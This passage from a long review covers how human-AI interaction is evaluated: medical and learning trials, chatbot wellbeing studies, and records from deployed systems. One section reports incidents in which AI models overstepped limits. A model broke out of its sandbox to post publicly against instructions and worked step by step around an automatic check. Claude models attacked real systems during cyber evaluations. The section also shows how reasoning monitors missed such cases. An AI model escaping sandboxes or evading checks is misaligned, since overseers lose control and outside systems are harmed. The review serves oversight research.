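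The second drop, of at least 34 points, came after a model had named a relevant condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Some participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which limited what the model could tell them.

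The scoring may exaggerate how much worse participants did than the models alone at identifying medical conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants gave short ones. This problem doesn't affect the scores for choosing an action, where participants using GPT-4o and Command R+ also did significantly worse than the models alone. The difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

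Common tests would not have predicted these results. The models did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but their scores were only weakly related to participants' success. When Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the results for real people.

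The simulation also got the pattern across scenarios wrong. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, whereas real participants varied. When simulated patients were one percentage point more accurate on a scenario, real participants were only 0.20 to 0.33 points more accurate at choosing an action, and no more accurate at naming conditions. These estimates are rough because each model had ten scenarios, but a developer who used the simulation to find the scenarios that give people trouble would have learned little.

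The participants were imagining the symptoms, and people who are really ill might describe them more carefully or be too frightened to do so. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, so the figures don't describe current models, which may ask better questions. But they show that a model can score almost perfectly on its own and still give its users no advantage. Only another experiment with people can establish whether that is true of a newer model.

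### Limits on harm over several rounds

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for developers to limit how often conversations with an AI make people abandon right answers. The method doesn't require predicting how people behave.

In each round, the person sends a message and a list of possible answers, and the AI replies with a message and a list of its own. The person decides when to stop. For example, someone estimating the number of triangles in a picture might list 11, 12 and 13, and the AI might respond with 13, 14 and 15. If the true number is 12, the AI has dropped a correct answer that the person had listed, which the researchers call *counterfactual harm*. If the true number is 14, the AI has supplied an answer that the person missed. If the AI had left out 14 in the last round, that would count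 as a *complementarity error*.

The user sets a limit for each kind of error, such as 5% for harm and 50% for missed complementarity. The user could also define these errors differently, for instance by counting harm only if the person had listed the right answer in two consecutive rounds.

The AI gives each possible answer y a probability p(y), and puts it on the list if

1 − p(y) ≤ a, when y is on the person's list

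1 − p(y) ≤ b, when it isn't

A higher threshold lets in less likely answers and makes the AI's list longer. The AI can't determine in advance which round will be the last, so it applies both thresholds in every round.

The thresholds change only after a problem ends and the right answer is known. For harm, the update is

new a = max(0, a + η(E − ε))

where E is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it didn't, ε is the limit, and η determines the size of the adjustment. The rule for b has the same form. With a limit of 5% and η = 0.1, each harmful case raises a by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005. One harmful case therefore balances 19 harmless ones, which is exactly the 5% limit.

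This leads to a guarantee for any number of problems T:

average harm ≤ ε + (1 + η)/(ηT)

This holds because once the threshold a reaches 1, every answer on the person's list also goes on the AI's list, so no harm can occur until a falls again. The threshold can therefore never exceed 1 + η. Every harmful case raises it, so there can't be many more such cases than the limit allows. With the values above, harm is at most 16% after 100 problems and 6.1% after 1,000. The proof makes no assumptions about the person, the AI or the order of the problems.

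But the guarantee is an average over all problems, including those where the person never had the right answer. If the person has the right answer in only half of them, a 5% limit allows harm in 10% of the cases where harm is possible. The method also requires the right answer after each problem, which a clinic might not have for months, if ever. An AI could meet both limits by listing nearly every possible answer, which would help nobody. "Complementarity" also has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this section, because a team could meet both limits and still do worse than the AI alone.

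Noorani and colleagues first tested the method on made-up patient records. GPT-4o-mini played a doctor who knew the patient's background and a few symptoms, and DeepSeek-Chat had other evidence. Both kinds of error settled near their limits. When the researchers allowed more harm, the simulated doctor more often gave up a correct first guess.

Noorani and colleagues also recruited 50 real people, and the medical trial is a good reason not to rely on simulated ones. Each participant saw a cluttered picture for one second and estimated how many shapes of a certain kind it contained. Every estimate was a range of three numbers. An AI with a blurred or otherwise degraded version of the picture responded with its own list of numbers. The participant then saw the picture again for half a second, revised the range, received another list from the AI and gave a final answer. The experiment included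 1,000 of these interactions.

The error rates again settled near their limits, although participants differed in skill and in how much they trusted the AI. With one version of the system, participants abandoned a correct range 35.3% of the time when the AI had left out the right number, and 5.1% of the time when it hadn't. With another version, they recovered from a wrong first range 35.8% of the time when the AI's list included the right number, and 6.4% of the time when it didn't.

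These gaps overstate how much the AI's list mattered, because the AI probably made more mistakes on difficult pictures, where people would also have been less sure of themselves. Comparing participants who were randomly assigned to different limits provides better evidence. People abandoned correct answers more often with the looser limit on harm, and recovered from mistakes more often with the stricter limit on missed complementarity. The experiment suggests that the limits can influence people's decisions, but counting shapes is much simpler than describing an illness, and most conversations don't have a short list of possible answers.

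### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose benchmarks called *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI do a task together and receive a joint score. The name comes from the term for teams of human and computer chess players. These benchmarks would give developers a reason to build models that work well with people, whereas ordinary benchmarks reward models for doing the work alone.

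One objection to these experiments is cost. Bean and colleagues paid each participant in their medical trial £2.25, or at least £1.20 for each of the 2,400 responses, before the cost of doctors, software and staff. Laban and colleagues' conversations with simulated users cost about 2.5 cents each. Experiments with people also take longer. Bean and colleagues took nearly eight weeks to collect their data, and a developer that releases a new model every few months couldn't repeat a trial like this for every version.

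These experiments are also hard to reproduce. A laboratory can run the same questions through a model again, but people who take part a second time have already had practice. A new group may have more experience with chatbots, so a higher score two years later might reflect better users instead of a better model. Privacy can also make results harder to check. Shi and colleagues did not release their participants' answers, to keep participants anonymous, and acknowledge that this limits what others can reproduce.

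Random assignment solves part of this problem. If an evaluator randomly assigns people from the same pool to an old model, a new model or no model at the same time, changes in the population affect all three groups equally, so the comparison remains fair even if the absolute scores can't be reproduced. To test for complementarity, the evaluator also has to run each model alone, which adds little to the cost. Most of the experiments in the 2026 meta-analysis left out this step.

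The cost of these experiments is easier to justify for products that give medical advice than for a new version of a spelling checker. But a session of an hour or less can't show whether people learn to use the AI better, or lose skills of their own, over weeks of use.

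## Studies of repeated use over weeks and months

Using an AI system every day for a month may change a person's skills and habits, or leave her attached to the system. She may already have changed by her twentieth session, so a test of a single session can't show how the twentieth will go. An evaluator can give a language model a ready-made history of nineteen conversations, but can't do the same for a person.

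### Interaction harms

Some researchers use the term *interaction harms* for damage that develops through repeated use, such as emotional dependence, gradual manipulation or relying on AI for too much of one's thinking. For example, a man who has just moved to a new city might talk with a chatbot every evening and, after three months, have stopped accepting invitations, even though each reply was kind and sensible.

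The case for studying these harms rests on three criticisms of existing safety tests. Most tests score single replies, so they miss effects that build up. They also treat users as if they were alike, although people use these systems differently and the systems respond differently to different people. Finally, they score the text instead of its effect on the reader. A judge's label of "manipulative" doesn't show that a message changed anyone's mind. Longer simulated conversations don't answer this last criticism, because they contain no person who could be affected.

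Once an experiment has shown that a certain kind of message harms people, evaluators could test a model by counting such messages in its replies, which would be cheaper than running another experiment with people. The argument for evaluating whole interactions shows only that current tests could miss interaction harms. Measuring how common or serious these harms are requires trials that follow people over time.

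### Judging what an interaction leaves behind

Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, proposes judging a way of working both by what it achieves now and by the skills, habits and relationships it leaves behind. To compare two arrangements, let Δ be the difference in their present performance and L the expected difference in the future value of what they leave behind. If switching between them costs nothing, the first arrangement is better when

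Δ + γL > 0

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the future.

For example, a trainee accountant uses an AI tool in January and works without it in February. One version of the tool gives answers and the other gives hints.

| Tool | January's score, with the tool | February's score, without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives answers | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Gives hints | 80 | 75 | 155 |

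The tool that gives answers leads to a score 10 points higher in January (Δ = 10) but 25 points lower in February (L = −25). If both months count equally, it is worse by 15 points overall. It would be the better choice if February counted less than 40% as much as January, or if the trainee could keep using it in February and score 90 again. The comparison therefore depends on whether people will later have to do the work, or check the AI's work, by themselves.

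Heydari distinguishes three claims that each need their own evidence: that an arrangement changes the person, that this change affects which arrangement works best later, and that measuring the change and responding to it is worthwhile. Nearly all the studies described below test only whether the person changes.

Comparisons over time can also mislead. In one of Heydari's examples, a person's score with AI falls from 90 to 85, while her score without it falls from 80 to 70. The AI's apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15, although she does worse both with and without it. If the AI scores 75 alone, complementarity (the team's score minus the higher of the two solo scores) stays at 10 points, so it does not reflect the decline either. Evaluators should therefore report the scores as well as the gaps between them.

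Testing people without the AI shows what they can do now, but not what they could have done if they had never used it. Estimating that requires a comparison group that learned without AI from the start.

### Skill after the help is gone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran such a comparison with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Classes had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without help.

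During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Its instructions also included the correct solutions and common mistakes. The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated from the control group's average and the estimated effect of each tool.

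| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17% (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 30%). GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged (confidence interval from about 9% lower to 7% higher). Guided help therefore largely avoided the loss but didn't demonstrably improve learning.

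GPT Base gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time, so students might have learned its mistakes. To check this, Bastani and colleagues compared problems it often got wrong with problems it usually got right. Its errors sharply lowered practice scores but had little clear effect on scores for the matching exam questions. This suggests the main problem was that students asked for solutions instead of working them out. However, GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, both had the right solutions and gave hints, so the trial doesn't show that hints alone would have been enough.

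Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the effect. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it. The exam came straight after practice, so the 17% measures how much less students learned from that session, not a loss of skills they already had.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among programmers. They randomly assigned 52 people to learn Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. After up to 35 minutes of work, everyone took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish the work significantly faster. Some participants spent over 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

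Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways participants used the assistant. Average quiz scores were between 65% and 86% for the three in which people stayed mentally engaged, for instance by asking only about concepts. The other three, which included handing over the whole task, had averages between 24% and 39%. This is weak evidence that asking better questions protects learning, because participants chose their own approach and each group contained only about four people on average.

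*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) also tested memory, comparing 29 students who used AI with 26 who didn't. Right after the session, 48% of the AI group accurately recalled a line from their own program, compared with 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% of the AI group and 4% of the others couldn't recall any line. But on one task the students without AI had worked for 11.4 minutes, compared with 5.9 for the AI group, so some of the difference may come from the extra practice.

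Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI while studying scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a later test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. These students were also more likely to break the rules of the first test. When the researchers excluded rule-breakers, the estimated gain was between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how they identified them, so cheating doesn't seem to explain the whole gain.

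A review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), reports that the gains in that experiment went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Students who used it to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. The review also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss occurred mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

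The most plausible explanation for these conflicting results is that AI harms learning when it replaces practice and can improve learning when it explains. The school experiment is the best support for this because the researchers, not the students, chose the type of help. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a benefit from a tool that teachers designed. A more direct test would be to give everyone the same model and randomly assign some people to receive only explanations and others only solutions.

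Studies that let people choose how much help to use are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later correctly solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people who found the puzzles difficult may have been more likely to ask. The researchers therefore modelled each person's initial ability separately from later changes in skill.

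The same problem affects a much longer study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. It looked for a pattern of practice that suggests AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. Strong programmers may use AI in ways that support their practice, or those whose skills suffered may never have qualified for the competitions.

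### Wellbeing and dependence

Studies of loneliness and attachment face the same difficulty, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

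The differences between these conditions were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used the neutral voice finished 0.04 points lower than those who used text, and those who used the engaging voice finished 0.03 points lower. Both differences are about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with freely chosen topics, but reduced emotional dependence on the chatbot.

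People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. These correlations therefore don't show that cutting down would help.

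Even the small effects of the voices are less certain than they would usually be in a randomised experiment, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for daily use, which the voices themselves affected. Use averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Six minutes is therefore typical for someone using that voice, but a person who uses text for that long may be unusually keen. Comparing people with equal daily use can thus mean comparing different kinds of people. An analysis without this adjustment would show the total effect of assigning someone to a voice, including any effect of the extra conversation.

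Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised the chatbot's personality instead. They recruited 2,028 UK adults for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone talked to the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers changed its internal activations h to

h + λv

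where v is a direction associated with seeking a relationship. At λ = 1, the model was warm and disclosed supposed feelings and experiences. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal. Each participant had one of five values of λ throughout. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional topics or UK politics.

At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking models (those with λ above 0) 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Averaged over the month, relationship-seeking models also raised *separation distress*, a measure of attachment based on sadness that the week's conversations had finished, by 6 points. This distress grew over the month, and faster with warmer models, even as participants felt less understood.

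Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the approaching end of the study may partly explain it. It doesn't explain the 6-point difference between the two kinds of model, since all participants faced the same loss of access.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, though some people would show this pattern by chance because ratings fluctuate. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The pattern is a possible warning sign of addiction but isn't enough to diagnose it.

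Using a relationship-seeking model for a month had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimated difference was zero (95% confidence interval ±0.05 standard deviations), which rules out a large average benefit or harm from the model's warmth. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This could mean emotional conversations did harm or political ones did some good.

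Neither trial randomly assigned people to different amounts of daily use, so neither shows whether heavy use causes loneliness. An experiment could assign people to 5 or 30 minutes a day, but researchers would need good safeguards if they suspected the longer sessions were harmful.

### Drop-out, changing models and short follow-up

The people who drop out of a long study may be the ones most affected by what it measures. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 (37.1%) answered the second survey about a year later. If 30% of those 439 had reported feeling worse, the true share among all 1,182 could be anywhere from 11% to 74%, depending on how many of the people who didn't respond also felt worse.

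The researchers used a *Heckman correction*, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results to account for this. The correction helps only if the model of who returns is right. The researchers also recorded zero use for the 108 returning participants who had given up chatbots, and got similar results when they excluded this group.

Preventing drop-out works better than correcting for it. In their trial, Kirk and colleagues paid bonuses for completed weeks and let participants miss one session a week. Of those who began the conversations, 91.2% reached the final session, and drop-out did not differ between the groups. If 30% of those who finished showed a given outcome, as in the earlier example, the figure for everyone who began would be between 27% and 36%.

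The AI can also change during a study. If a company updates its chatbot halfway through a year-long survey, the results describe a mixture of versions. The comparison in a randomised trial stays fair if an update reaches every group at once, but not if it changes only the voice mode. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by using one openly available model throughout, but it was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

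Short follow-up is the hardest problem to solve. Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered concepts that participants had used "just a few minutes before", according to Anthropic's summary, and the Turkish students took each exam in the same session as the practice. A four-week trial can detect early attachment but can't show what happens after a year. The Character.AI and Codeforces studies cover much longer periods, but they did not use random assignment.

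*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) studied an AI tutor in UK classrooms, with human tutors checking its messages. The researchers warn that the human tutors may have learned from the AI and used its methods in sessions without it, which would make the AI's advantage look smaller. They recommend following students for longer to see whether the gains last.

Keeping a comparison group away from AI for months is also difficult. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they couldn't tell whether the overall fall in loneliness during their study came from ChatGPT or the time of year. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) added a non-AI control group and checked every day that participants were doing their assigned task. In an earlier trial it describes, the control group kept using AI as usual, so the comparison measured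 the effect of extra AI use rather than the effect of using AI at all.

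## What records of deployed systems show

Companies that run AI systems continuously collect records of how people use them, without recruiting participants or paying them to stay. These records can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But because nobody controlled the conditions, it is often unclear how common a failure is or what caused it.

### A model that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI described its own limited use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. When a restriction blocked the model, it often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

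In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. Reviewing the model's actions the next day would have been too late to prevent this.

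Persistence can cause such failures even if a model is no better at any single attempt. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 3% chance of success. A model that gives up after five attempts gets through 14% of the time, while one that makes 60 attempts gets through 84% of the time. Tests designed for models that give up early would miss most of this risk.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to obtain them. When an automatic check blocked it, the model continued with steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. It wrote to the user that it was trying to get past the check, so anyone who read its messages alongside its actions could have seen what was wrong.

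OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these. Its existing tests had not captured the failures, so it built new tests based on them. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, made sessions easier for users to inspect and added a monitor that reviews whole trajectories. OpenAI reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures.

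### From checking actions to reviewing trajectories

OpenAI's monitor checks where the model's steps are leading and whether the model is getting around a limit the user or the company has set, rather than whether each single step is allowed. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. However, the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the situations exactly. The replay also used the kinds of failure that had prompted the new safeguards, so it is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds.

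The severity ratings also depend on what counts as harm. In one case that OpenAI rated low-severity, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried and failed to get into other employees' machines without good reason. An evaluator checking only outcomes would find little damage in either case, but one checking the model's actions might rate both attempts as serious.

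Reviewing trajectories has drawbacks too. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions, and a check on each one has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, the check will interrupt 63% of such sessions at least once. A single review at the end would cause fewer false alarms, but it would come too late to prevent harm. A monitor that can step in has to evaluate the trajectory repeatedly as it grows, which gives it more chances to be wrong. If a false alarm stops an agent overnight, the agent might sit idle until morning.

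OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It has not published a false-alarm rate. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but without the number of sessions, this doesn't show how rare such failures are.

Long runs are still a small part of ordinary use. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, its programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026. A random sample of records would contain very few long runs, so reviewers have to look for them specifically.

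### Searching 481 million transcripts

Companies also search old records after something goes wrong. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The seven runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

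Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents and disclosed them in July. To work quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from evaluations that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering records for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which a closer reading of the original 141,000 transcripts would not have uncovered.

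Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four again is some evidence that the search worked. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. But one that caught 70% would find all four 24% of the time, so this search could still have missed other incidents. Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it designed the search, which made them easier to find.

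Reading more of a record doesn't always lead to a better judgement. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and found it would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them the results of single actions without the earlier history. A monitor that sees only actions and their results may therefore catch cases that one reading the full reasoning misses.

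Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it reported that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic later wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs.

A transcript also records only one of the ways a run could have gone. In one incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the new runs. The original transcript alone would have made the model look much more cautious than it was.

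Like OpenAI, Anthropic turned its incidents into new tests. None of its earlier tests had both given the model mixed signals about whether an exercise was real and set it a task with no permitted solution. In a simulation of this situation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed scenario would produce, because an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour.

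### Asking the model to assess its own conversations

Customers have so many conversations with Claude that reviewing them has to take little compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude review its own conversations. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. Claude names the kind of harm, gives a priority for human review, records whether it refused and explains its assessment in one sentence. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

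On Claude Fable 5, the method found 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* adds that the system covers a large share of Claude's traffic. The system supports later review and doesn't block requests.

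When misuse is rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 out of a million conversations. Self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 9,990 others, so only 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. If the stronger classifier would flag 10,000 instead, the share would rise to 44%. The priority scores let reviewers start with the cases that look most serious.

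These figures measure agreement between two automated systems. If both overlook the same kind of misuse, it doesn't appear in the results. Some apparent false positives may also be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

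Other harms involve no misuse by the user. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the AI might *disempower* users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgement with its own, or leading them to hand over personal decisions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

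The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. The rate of moderate or severe risk was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks for advice about a partner.

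Many of these patterns developed over long conversations. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users across 50 to more than 100 exchanges, specifying the wording, the emojis and how long to wait before sending them. Users copied the messages almost word for word and came back for the next one. Help with a single message would look harmless, but these users had let Claude handle much of a relationship. In most groups of conversations with distorted beliefs, the problem grew as the conversation went on.

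The accuracy of the ratings is hard to judge. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a person's, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet that standard on all but the severe ones. The initial filter also removed just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, which makes the reported rates slightly too low.

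Transcripts also rarely show what happened to the user afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions against their own values in 0.018%. For example, some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, and later wrote "it wasn't me". But a user who lost a friend after sending such a message would not be counted if they never mentioned it to Claude.

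For this reason, Sharma and colleagues regard the figures as probable lower bounds. But rates this low are also sensitive to false positives. If the judge wrongly flagged signs of a regretted action in one conversation in 10,000, these errors would account for more than half of the 0.018%.

It is also unclear how many people were affected. The 1,140 conversations could come from 1,140 people or from 114 people with ten conversations each, and these would be very different problems. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so they couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

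User feedback from late 2024 to late 2025 showed moderate or severe risks becoming more common, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time. The new models may have caused the increase, but different people may also have started to leave feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Without a comparison group that kept using the old model, researchers can't separate these explanations using the records.

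Users rated the risky conversations higher than average. A company that relied on those ratings to find harmful conversations would therefore tend to miss them.

### What companies report about long conversations

After cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or how long the conversations were.

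The Decoder later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further progress in tests with long conversations, where safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases where a user might harm someone else.

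These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying scores. If a 50% improvement means the rate of safe replies rose by half, the rate was at most 67% before. It could have gone from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so a low starting rate would not contradict the earlier 95% figure. Anthropic's results for continuing old conversations about suicide and self-harm are more useful because they show how often each model responded appropriately.

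OpenAI has also begun to look for risks that develop across several conversations. A request may seem ordinary on its own but worrying if the same person talked about harming someone the day before. ChatGPT can now receive *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across conversations improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors, which could lead ChatGPT to respond too cautiously to someone who had done nothing worrying.

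### Access for independent reviewers

Most of this evidence comes from companies studying their own products. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who says of such reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyses real conversations with AI.

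In spring 2026, Anthropic let outside teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of its usage data. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the teams received only the resulting categories and counts. They were free to publish findings that reflected badly on Anthropic. The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

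This arrangement protects users' privacy, but makes labelling mistakes hard to find because the researchers can't compare a label with the conversation behind it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), if Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault even when nothing important went wrong. Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable". It removed one question's results from the Oxford data because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories.

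The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, so some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

Anthropic also removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the categories in each study, mainly those describing how users had got around its safeguards, so outsiders couldn't use this data to study those methods. Each study drew a separate random sample and had no way to follow the same users over time.

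METR has much wider access for its investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and covers individual transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. METR can also interview Anthropic's employees, who have permission to share confidential information.

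## Training systems on whole interactions

Developers can use whole interactions to train a system as well as to test it. If they reward the system for how a conversation turns out, it may learn to ask useful questions and keep track of what the user wants. It may also learn to influence the user or the score.

### Why rewards for single replies discourage questions

Chat models learn much of their behaviour through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then makes highly rated replies more likely. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *COLLABLLM* that this favours quick, complete answers, because a question the model asks is scored before it can help.

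In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words with the NLTK software library. One reply supplies a function at once, but the function also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Another reply asks which splitting method the user prefers, how to handle errors and whether the library is installed.

One reply gave a finished function, and the other asked the user questions. A judge of helpfulness rated the function higher. A check for working code gave both replies zero, because the function was wrong and the questions contained no code. The questions proved useful only later, when the user's answers led to a function that passed every test.

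### Scoring a reply by what follows

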